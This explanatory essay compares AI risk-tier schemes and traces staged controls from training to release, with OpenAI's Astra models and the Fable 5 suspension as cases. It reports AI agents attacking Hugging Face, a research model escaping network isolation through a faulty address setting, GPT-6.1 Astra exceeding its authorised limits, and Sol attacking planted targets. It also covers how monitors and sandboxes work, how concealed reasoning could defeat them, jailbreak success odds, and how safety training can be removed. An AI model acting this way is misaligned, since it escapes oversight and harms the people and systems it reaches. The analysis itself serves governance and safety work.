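The EU AI Act also classifies systems by their use. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes four tiers, from prohibited practices such as social scoring down to uses with minimal risk. The high-risk tier includes listed uses in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the amended start dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. But a general-purpose model has no single use, so classifying by use suits finished products better than the models inside them.

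The remaining indicator is who has access. Chan and colleagues stress that biological risk depends on users' expertise, intentions and equipment as well as on the AI. They cite an analysis in which 61.5% of the biological AI tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source. In the same analysis, a tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how easy it was to obtain, so a regulator can't infer that an openly available tool is harmless.

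Access also affects whether a test result stays valid. Toh and Jain cite researchers who spent less than $200 on computing to remove the safety training from a published model, Llama 2-Chat 70B. An evaluation of the original model would reveal little about the modified copy.

Restricting access to a system doesn't make it safe, since most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act may apply to models that a company keeps in-house.

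### Combining the indicators

MAIAM uses four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the system's domain, and a combined measure of declared use and demonstrated safety. Each axis indicates a tier from 1 to 3, and the system gets the highest:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

Anyone may use a Tier 1 system, even anonymously. Tier 2 requires users to identify themselves and adds usage controls that are stricter for more capable systems. Only vetted organisations may use Tier 3 systems, and only for vetted purposes. A developer can't lower a capable system's tier by calling it educational. If the developer hasn't supplied the safety evidence, the system may go into the next higher tier until the developer does.

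ARC is in effect another highest-score rule, though it looks like a weighted score. A company rates its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how sensitive its data is and whether people can undo its actions, and ARC averages the ratings. But any 3 puts the agent in the top tier, and if there is no 3, any 2 puts it in the middle tier. The average never changes the result, because it can reach 1.5, the stated threshold for the middle tier, only if at least one rating is 2 or more, and that rating already puts the agent in the middle tier or above.

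Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. But one mistaken score can raise the tier. If each score had an independent 5% chance of being a mistaken 3, a harmless system would reach the top tier 19% of the time with four axes and 46% with twelve.

ARC already puts few systems in its lowest tier. Of the seven example agents that Liu and colleagues classify, four are in the top tier and three in the middle. Even a tool that only suggests code is in the middle tier, although they list its expected tier as the lowest in their table of coding tools.

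Another approach is to set a separate trigger for each danger. Xavier recommends distinguishing misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society, and setting in advance the conditions that would trigger independent review or suspension. AI companies' own capability levels work similarly. The controls can then fit the danger, so a model that is good at virology gets strict screening of biological requests without new limits on its accounting work. But someone has to foresee each danger and find a way to measure it.

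### The same model as a study aid and a trader

Suppose a company uses one model in two products, and tests put the model's capability in MAIAM's middle tier. One product is a study aid that answers trainees' questions about published textbooks and remembers only the current session. The other is a trading agent that buys and sells shares for days at a time, while a person watches and can intervene.

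Under MAIAM, the study aid is in Tier 2 because of the model's capability, although its autonomy, domain and purpose all indicate Tier 1. The trading agent is in Tier 3 because it has delegated authority and works in financial markets, which Toh and Jain class as a high-consequence domain.

Under ARC, the study aid scores 2 for its session memory and 1 for everything else, which puts it in the middle tier. For the trading agent, the company could copy Liu and colleagues' example scores for transaction agents, which include algorithmic traders. Those scores total 15, which is also in the middle tier. But the example scores action authority as 1, which is meant for systems that only read or advise, while ARC's rubric assigns a 3 to full authority to execute transactions. Correcting this score raises the total to 17 and puts the agent in the top tier.

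| Product | MAIAM | ARC | A plain average, with 1.5 as the line for the middle tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study aid | Middle | Middle | 1.08, lowest |
| Trading agent, with the example scores | Top | Middle | 1.25, lowest |
| Trading agent, with action authority corrected | Top | Top | 1.42, lowest |

Averaging the scores would put an agent with full trading authority in the lowest tier, which is a good reason to use the highest score instead. But ARC's result then depends on a single number that the company fills in itself, and that number is wrong in the framework's own example.

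MAIAM and ARC agree here partly by coincidence, because ARC mostly measures reach, while MAIAM combines reach with capability. If the company switched to a frontier model, the study aid would move to MAIAM's Tier 3, and trainees would have to get access through a vetted organisation. Its ARC tier wouldn't change, because none of ARC's twelve dimensions measures the model's capability. If the study aid began to remember trainees from month to month, it would join the trading agent in ARC's top tier, but its MAIAM tier would probably stay the same.

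The EU AI Act's use-based tiers could reverse the order, ranking a study aid above a share-trading system. Education is on the high-risk list, so a study aid that also graded trainees might qualify. Share trading is not among the high-risk areas that Legal 500 names. The tiers reflect potential harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so they don't necessarily follow the size of a financial loss.

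### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's proposed Advanced AI Framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research and development budget above $1 billion a year.

Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a draft federal bill based on the framework. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause damage above $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that only the Department of Commerce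 could act, by asking a federal judge to halt the model.

Anthropic's scheme allows the government to block a model only if it meets the size, spending and danger tests, whereas a highest-score rule imposes strict controls after one bad result. If each test independently caught 90% of dangerous models, only 73% would meet all three. A company that spent $200 million a year on research and earned little would fall outside the framework however dangerous its model was. A trading agent about to cause a $5 billion crash would meet the damage test, but the government couldn't block it unless the crash involved a cyberattack or a loss of control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) makes a similar objection about AI-powered fraud.

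The Hugging Face incident involved both a cyberattack and agents outside their developer's control. But Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The danger test concerns foreseeable risk, so small past losses don't rule out a finding of danger. The government would still have to convince a judge that far worse harm was imminent.

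The scheme is easier to defend as two tiers. Size and spending determine which developers must test their models and publish the results, and the danger test determines which models a court may stop. Stopping a model is much more disruptive than testing it, so it should require more evidence. Anthropic also has reason to fear misuse of the power to stop models, since the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

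That defence doesn't address the omitted dangers or the difficulty of updating the rules. The framework recommends reviewing which developers it covers at least once a year, and acknowledges that a capability threshold may become necessary. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override many state laws, any stronger rule would have to come from Congress.

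### Systems near a line

Very similar systems face different rules if they fall on opposite sides of a tier boundary. The EU's presumption applies to a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP but not to one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵. In the earlier stringency model, the best level of control rises smoothly with the logarithm of the uncontrolled harm. Suppose that one tier covers a tenfold range of harm, its controls suit the logarithmic midpoint of that range, and each unit of control costs 10. Just below the tier's upper boundary, the controls are 1.15 units too loose, which raises the total cost of harm and control by 10.1. Just above its lower boundary, they are 1.15 units too strict, which raises the total by only 4.7. This favours setting each tier's controls for its more dangerous systems.

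Developers also have an incentive to keep their systems just below the threshold for a higher tier. A company could stop training slightly short of 10²⁵ FLOP and let the model use more computation when it answers. It could also describe an agent as supervised even though the supervisor approves everything. Tiers are a proxy for risk, and when developers optimise for a low tier, that tier becomes weaker evidence of low risk.

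A highest-score rule stops a developer from gaming the result by improving several harmless properties to offset a dangerous one. California's revenue test counts affiliates, so a company can't avoid it by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

Developers can also choose a lenient evaluator. Suppose each of five independent evaluators has an 80% chance of recognising that a model belongs in the top tier. A developer that consults all five and submits the most favourable report has a 67% chance of getting a lower tier, compared with 20% if a regulator picks one evaluator at random. The developer is then using best-of-n selection on the safety test. In its framework, Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random. Yet according to Hashim, the draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves.

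Even an honest classification goes out of date. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ARC provides only a snapshot, and recommend repeating it after any significant change. Xavier would add a review every three or six months to cover incidents, near misses, model updates and changes in autonomy. Fixed dates are a useful safeguard because the company might otherwise decide that no change was significant.

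### An indicator for optimisation pressure

None of these schemes directly measures how hard a developer has optimised a system against a flawed proxy. Training compute comes closest, but it combines the compute used for learning from text with the compute used for reinforcement learning against a score. A rule based on total compute could easily treat DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero alike, despite their very different exploit rates.

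One possible indicator is the ratio of the optimisation pressure a developer has applied to the amount its feedback can support. In the earlier example based on Aouad and colleagues' bound, the useful budget was 7.6 nats, so a model trained to 30 nats would have a ratio of about four. The bound rests on a simplified model, and different training methods use KL divergence differently, so a high ratio would be a reason for closer testing but couldn't set a tier by itself. The ratio also wouldn't count pressure applied after training. To cover that, a company could report how many attempts or agents it runs per task and how it selects among them.

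Throughout training, an evaluator could also compare the score a developer trains on with the score on hidden tests. If the training score kept rising while the hidden-test score fell, the developer would have passed the point where more optimisation helps.

The most direct check would be to give the system hard or impossible tasks with planted shortcuts and count how often it cheats. This measures the effect of optimisation pressure, which matters more for safety than the amount. But developers could train their models to avoid the known shortcuts, and the models might switch to others, as Beigi and colleagues' model did, so evaluators would have to keep the shortcuts secret and replace them regularly.

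## How controls tighten from training to release

A risk tier sets the controls a system needs at one moment, but the system keeps changing. A coding agent halfway through training has no customers, and nobody yet knows how it behaves. A few months later, it may have passed many tests and be in use at thousands of companies. Some AI developers therefore use staged controls, which change as a system moves from training to use by their own staff and then to wider release.

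### From the first test to full release

Staged controls begin with a test of what the model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for the most severe risks, testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available, since a determined attacker would try to do the same.

The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of tested ability at which stricter controls become due. The comparison needs a safety margin. Suppose the threshold for a coding agent is the ability to complete 60% of a large class of hacking tasks, and the developer tests the agent on a sample of 100. An unlucky sample could understate the agent's ability by 8 points. Better tools might add another 7, and further training before the next test another 10. To be safe, the developer should tighten controls at a score of 35%.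 The drawback is that some agents that would never have reached 60% also get the stricter controls.

OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, but relies more on judgement than on a fixed margin. It starts preparing safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and its advisers can ask for a deeper investigation when automated tests are inconclusive.

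Past the threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are enough. It can do this with a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an agent with no network connection, the developer might argue that the agent can't reach anyone to attack, and cite a long series of failed attempts to break out. That argument no longer holds if the agent is connected to the internet, even though the model is the same. The developer then needs evidence about how the agent behaves, or about how quickly somebody would stop it.

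If the developer decides to go ahead, it can give the model to a small group first, watch for misuse and failures, and then widen access or withdraw the model. Withdrawal works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### High and Critical ability

OpenAI's framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to such harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

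| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
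| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

The main difference between the High and Critical levels is when the controls start. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and OpenAI must protect it from theft while developing it. A model with High cyber ability also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Under the framework, OpenAI will also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

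OpenAI's staff set out the test results in a Capabilities Report and the case for the safeguards in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews both. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose different conditions. The company's top leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

These thresholds depend on ability alone. A model that cheats at every opportunity but is poor at hacking, biology and AI research would cross none of them. A model's conduct matters only later, when OpenAI judges whether the safeguards on a High or Critical model are sufficient. If such a model tends to undermine its safeguards, the argument that they are sufficient must hold despite that tendency.

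The April 2025 text is the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has since set out how the company meets European and Californian law, but OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own decisions about the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

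### What replaces the sandbox

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company now controls a model from training onwards. A model goes through three stages, which are research, internal deployment to OpenAI's staff, and external deployment to everyone else. It needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. At each stage OpenAI combines four layers of protection. It trains the model to be aligned, restricts what it can reach (sandboxing), blocks particular requests or actions, and monitors what the model does.

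During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how well aligned the model is. It trains frontier models without live internet access. Each model works with restricted privileges inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the model from the real one, and further barriers cut the whole computer cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.

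OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system, in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

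According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November account, OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The order itself could take up to an hour under the August procedure. An hour is fast enough for an attack that builds up over days, as the one on Hugging Face did, but too slow for one that takes ten minutes, which the sandbox still has to contain.

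In internal deployment, employees can give the model access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. A tight sandbox would block this access, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, automatic limits and real-time monitoring. IT之家 reports that these controls focus on attempts to bypass security restrictions and on leaks of sensitive data. External deployment adds users whose intentions OpenAI doesn't know, which makes it more important to block harmful requests.

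At each new stage, OpenAI loosens the limits on the model's reach but requires more evidence of safety. The safety case from the previous stage can't justify the looser limits, because it may have depended on the restrictions that OpenAI is about to remove.

OpenAI uses several layers so that when one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. This helps less if the layers tend to fail together. If four layers each independently stopped 90% of harmful actions, one in 10,000 would get past them all. But if a shared weakness defeated every layer in 1% of cases, about one in 100 would get through, a hundred times as many. Concealed reasoning could be such a weakness, because it can produce false results in both alignment tests and monitoring of the model at work.

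### Astra from warning to release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to which OpenAI applied its Critical rules. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in Astra. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It rightly left a safety margin by taking these steps before it had established that Astra's cyber ability was Critical.

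The attack on Hugging Face had already led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August the largest planned training run was still on hold while OpenAI did smaller runs to check its safeguards and the models' behaviour. It restarted a large run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but its training data might have included some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.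 Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the host computer, and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI was right not to wait for more examples, because wrongly clearing a model could lead to a disaster, while wrongly calling it Critical leads to some unnecessary precautions. A sceptic could still object that a browser and an operating system are not the "many" critical systems in OpenAI's definition.

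The company announced on the same day that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, a claim that needs stronger evidence. In OpenAI's tests of tricks for getting round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten different tricks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one worked. Refusals therefore can't be the main defence against a persistent attacker. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers, which are models that look for misuse, and investigates suspicious accounts.

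OpenAI tested Astra's conduct with the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It planted targets in the surrounding systems and watched whether the model would attack them instead of doing its task. Without the safeguards of the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused one of its actions.

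Those results are good evidence that training had reduced this particular kind of misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about rare failures. If there had been 300 tests, for instance, a true rate of 1% would still have been just about compatible with seeing no attempts. At that rate, 20,000 agents working on similar tasks would make about 200 attempts. OpenAI also released Astra with extra monitoring of its chain of thought, which is worth having even though that text has become a less reliable guide.

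When OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, to be followed by security professionals in Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but when another company's software uses Astra through OpenAI's API, the task will stop.

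### A standard written after the threshold

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update its rules before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from that year, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical ability. But in August 2026, Astra already existed and OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

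While OpenAI worked out the new requirements, it paused the work that failed them and continued some smaller-scale work that passed. The framework arguably allows this, because OpenAI had not yet designated Astra as Critical, and by the time it did, it had set stricter requirements. Stopping all development might also have delayed the safety tests, which OpenAI moved to the more secure environments first.

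Only 25 days passed between the warning and the announcement that the safeguards were sufficient. In that time OpenAI decided what safeguards a Critical model needed, built many of them, tested them and judged the results. A company that writes a standard when it already has a finished product to release has a strong incentive to choose one the product can meet. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI resisted that incentive.

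Nobody can specify good safeguards for abilities that nobody has seen, which limits the usual remedy of writing the requirements early. A more realistic version would set the tests and pass marks in advance and leave the choice of safeguards open. For example, OpenAI could have decided in 2025 what share of break-out attempts a sandbox had to withstand.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed in the laboratory

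On 20 September, less than three weeks after Astra's release began, a research model in training found a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to get past its network isolation and gain limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

The Wall Street Journal then reported, in a story Reuters relayed on 28 September, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI's November account confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* shows that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has followed.

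OpenAI released the first Astra even though the model had crossed the highest capability threshold, but held back GPT-6.1 because of its behaviour. The models had to pass tests chosen according to their capability, and whether they passed depended on how they behaved. This is better than tying strictness to capability alone. GPT-6.1's failure also suggests that alignment does not improve steadily from one version to the next, since OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model to date. However, OpenAI was raising its standards during these months, so GPT-6.1 may have failed a harder test than the one the first Astra passed.

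Decisions of this kind are only as good as the tests of behaviour they rely on, and those tests are proxies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts this, because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test they were taking respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it realises it is being tested. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. They are less useful for predicting how often a model will misbehave, which a release decision requires.

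### Anthropic drops its pause, and Google DeepMind keeps its levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to assign models to safety levels, each with its own required protections, and included a promise not to proceed without them. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, "that could result in a world that is less safe." Anthropic now commits to delaying for safety only if it is in the lead. If competitors have strong protections, it plans to at least match them, but it won't delay if it fails to do so after considerable effort.

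Anthropic has replaced the old levels with a requirement that its staff make a strong argument that the risk is acceptable. It publishes a plan for improving its safeguards and, every three to six months, a report on overall risk, with outside review in some circumstances. Senior executives, the board and the trust that helps govern the company must approve major advances in capability.

Mowshowitz thinks that little of this would stop a release. He objects that Anthropic both writes the argument and judges whether it is good enough, and that a company can always convince itself when enough is at stake. He reports that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic disagrees and thinks the new policy still pushes the company to reduce risks and helps the industry agree on good practice. Mowshowitz is a severe critic, but his account shows how differently two leading developers treat the danger from cyber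 ability. OpenAI moved to its strictest level because of it, while Anthropic's new policy, by his account, no longer tracks it.

The company's reason for dropping the pause is worth taking seriously. Suppose a careful developer's model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 3% chance. If all the customers would move to the rival during a pause, pausing would make a disaster more likely. But this argument works only if the rival is in fact more careless and would take over the work. Developers tend to believe this of each other, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will pause.

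OpenAI's framework makes a similar allowance with more conditions. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

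The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework stays closer to the older approach. It defines critical capability levels, and the company uses early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind is therefore concerned that a model can be dangerous before any customer has it.

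### A month for the government

Under a US order of 2 June 2026, developers of models with advanced cyber ability can volunteer to give the government a pre-release preview of up to 30 days. The cyber criterion is well chosen for a model like Astra because it depends on a tested ability, but it would miss a model whose main danger lay in biology.

Thirty days is also long compared with recent release schedules. OpenAI promised on 7 August to have government agencies test Astra, and began releasing it 27 days later. A full 30-day preview starting that day would have ended after the release began. A developer who expects to fall a month behind a competitor may decline to volunteer or offer a shorter preview, so the order is likely to have the most effect on developers who already want outside scrutiny.

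### Outside evaluators

OpenAI's own staff run most of the tests described above, and its leaders decide how to act on the results. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team responsible for this work. OpenAI denies disbanding it. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

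In the same month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training. Apollo Research will check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it.

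Apollo's work shows how an outsider can test a safety case claim by claim. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that the monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim supports the two before it, because a clean record in tests and internal use would be much less reassuring if a model could plan subversion without leaving any trace in its reasoning.

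A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the deal falls short of that pledge.

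Outside evaluation is still an improvement on a company that only examines itself. An evaluator who sees the training data can check whether OpenAI trained the model on material very similar to the test, which nobody can learn from a published score. But the evaluators only inspect and report, and OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release the model. A four-month project may also end after the model it examined is out of date.

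### When controls can loosen

The companies have written far more about when to tighten controls than about when to relax them. The clearest rule for weakening safeguards in OpenAI's framework depends on a rival's conduct, but a rival's recklessness doesn't show that OpenAI's own model is safe. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. It plans to adjust them and widen access, but its September announcement sets no error rate or period of good conduct that would justify these changes.

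Without such a rule, controls could stay in place long after the reason for them has gone, or be dropped under commercial pressure when nothing has changed. A developer could avoid both problems by setting separate thresholds for tightening and loosening controls. For example, it might tighten them if confirmed unauthorised actions exceeded one in 10,000 tasks, and loosen them only when it was 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. The gap would prevent a few lucky weeks from reversing a decision.

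To be that confident about the stricter line, the developer would need about 300,000 tasks with no incidents. Users of a popular product could supply them within hours, but 100 testers who each gave the model ten tasks a day would need 300 days. Because few people use the model in a limited release, the possible harm stays small but evidence accumulates slowly. The developer can widen access in steps, accepting less certain estimates while few people have the model, or run far more tests in simulation, which may not match real use.

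## What strict controls cost

While a developer gathers evidence from a limited release, everyone outside that release goes without the model. The stringency formula combined this loss with every other drawback of control in a single parameter, k. Critics of strict controls argue, in effect, that k is higher than safety advocates assume, or that the controls prevent less harm than they promise. Two episodes in 2026 provided figures for parts of that dispute. A US government order made a leading model unavailable to everyone for 19 days, and Anthropic gave a model with exceptional hacking ability to selected defenders while withholding it from the public.

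### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), legal commentators saw the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model.

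The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. According to White House adviser David Sacks, as relayed by the newsletter AI For Humans, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

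The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company had also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, prompt reports of serious safeguard failures, and staff and computing power for joint research.

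Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put the loss at $12 million an hour, according to Traders Union's *Garry Tan*. He multiplied 5 million developers by $90 an hour, then by the 17.8% of work that Fable 5 had been handling and by a 15% productivity gain. This comes to about $5.5 billion over 19 days, but only if all those developers work around the clock and the 15% figure is right.

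In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tested whether developers got less done while Fable 5 was suspended. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that a project accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3, so the true effect could easily be zero. The developers didn't slow down either, opening 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release and 5.2 after its return.

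Most of them had switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on a standard coding benchmark, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. They lost the difference in performance between two good models, which is worth much less than having a good model at all.

This measure would hardly reflect better code or an afternoon saved, though. Projects were already accepting about 93% of these developers' changes within a week, and in a sample that Hua checked, the developers themselves had approved 95% of the accepted changes. People with harder work may also have lost more. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a test made of real freelance projects, in which Fable 5 completed 16.1% to a professional standard, about twice as many as Opus 4.8.

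The timing also limited the harm. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that few companies had built anything important on a model that was three days old. Hua's result is good evidence that a short interruption does little harm when a model is new and a close substitute exists. We can't infer much from it about withdrawing a model that hospitals have relied on for a year.

### The price of waiting

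A delay before release similarly deprives users of the new model's improvements for as long as it lasts. If a developer tests every model for 30 days before release, users are always 30 days behind, but the lag doesn't grow with each release, provided the developer can train the next model in the meantime. A 30-day delay now takes up more of the time between a leading laboratory's frontier releases. R&D World (2026) cites a median gap of 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023.

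There is better evidence on long delays from medicine. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) studied how long US regulators took to approve high-risk medical devices. The first device of its kind spent 7.2 months longer in review than later ones, which Stern estimated would add at least 7% to the cost of bringing it to market. Small firms were less likely to introduce the first device of a kind. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, but approval became much faster once the regulator published objective guidelines.

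The size of that effect won't be the same in AI, where seven months is more than four model generations and developers can keep revising a product after release. The finding about guidelines probably applies to AI too, because a developer who doesn't know what evidence a regulator wants will waste time producing the wrong kind.

What if the benefits at stake are much larger than a better coding assistant? Charles Jones (2024), an economist at Stanford, weighs them against the risk of human extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, say 10% a year, and carries a yearly extinction risk δ, say 1%. Society chooses how long to run it before stopping both the growth and the risk. It should stop when another year's growth is worth exactly what another year's risk costs, which happens when

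v(c) = g/δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the current level c. Jones puts it at about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. With his numbers, g/δ is 10, so society should start using AI and stop when v reaches 10.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, society should pursue AI for 40 years, by which time consumption would have risen 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction would be 33%. If welfare instead approaches a ceiling, following 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1, society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and an accumulated risk of 4.4%. If the risk is 2% a year, the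 growth rate is only five times the risk, and society shouldn't start at all under either assumption.

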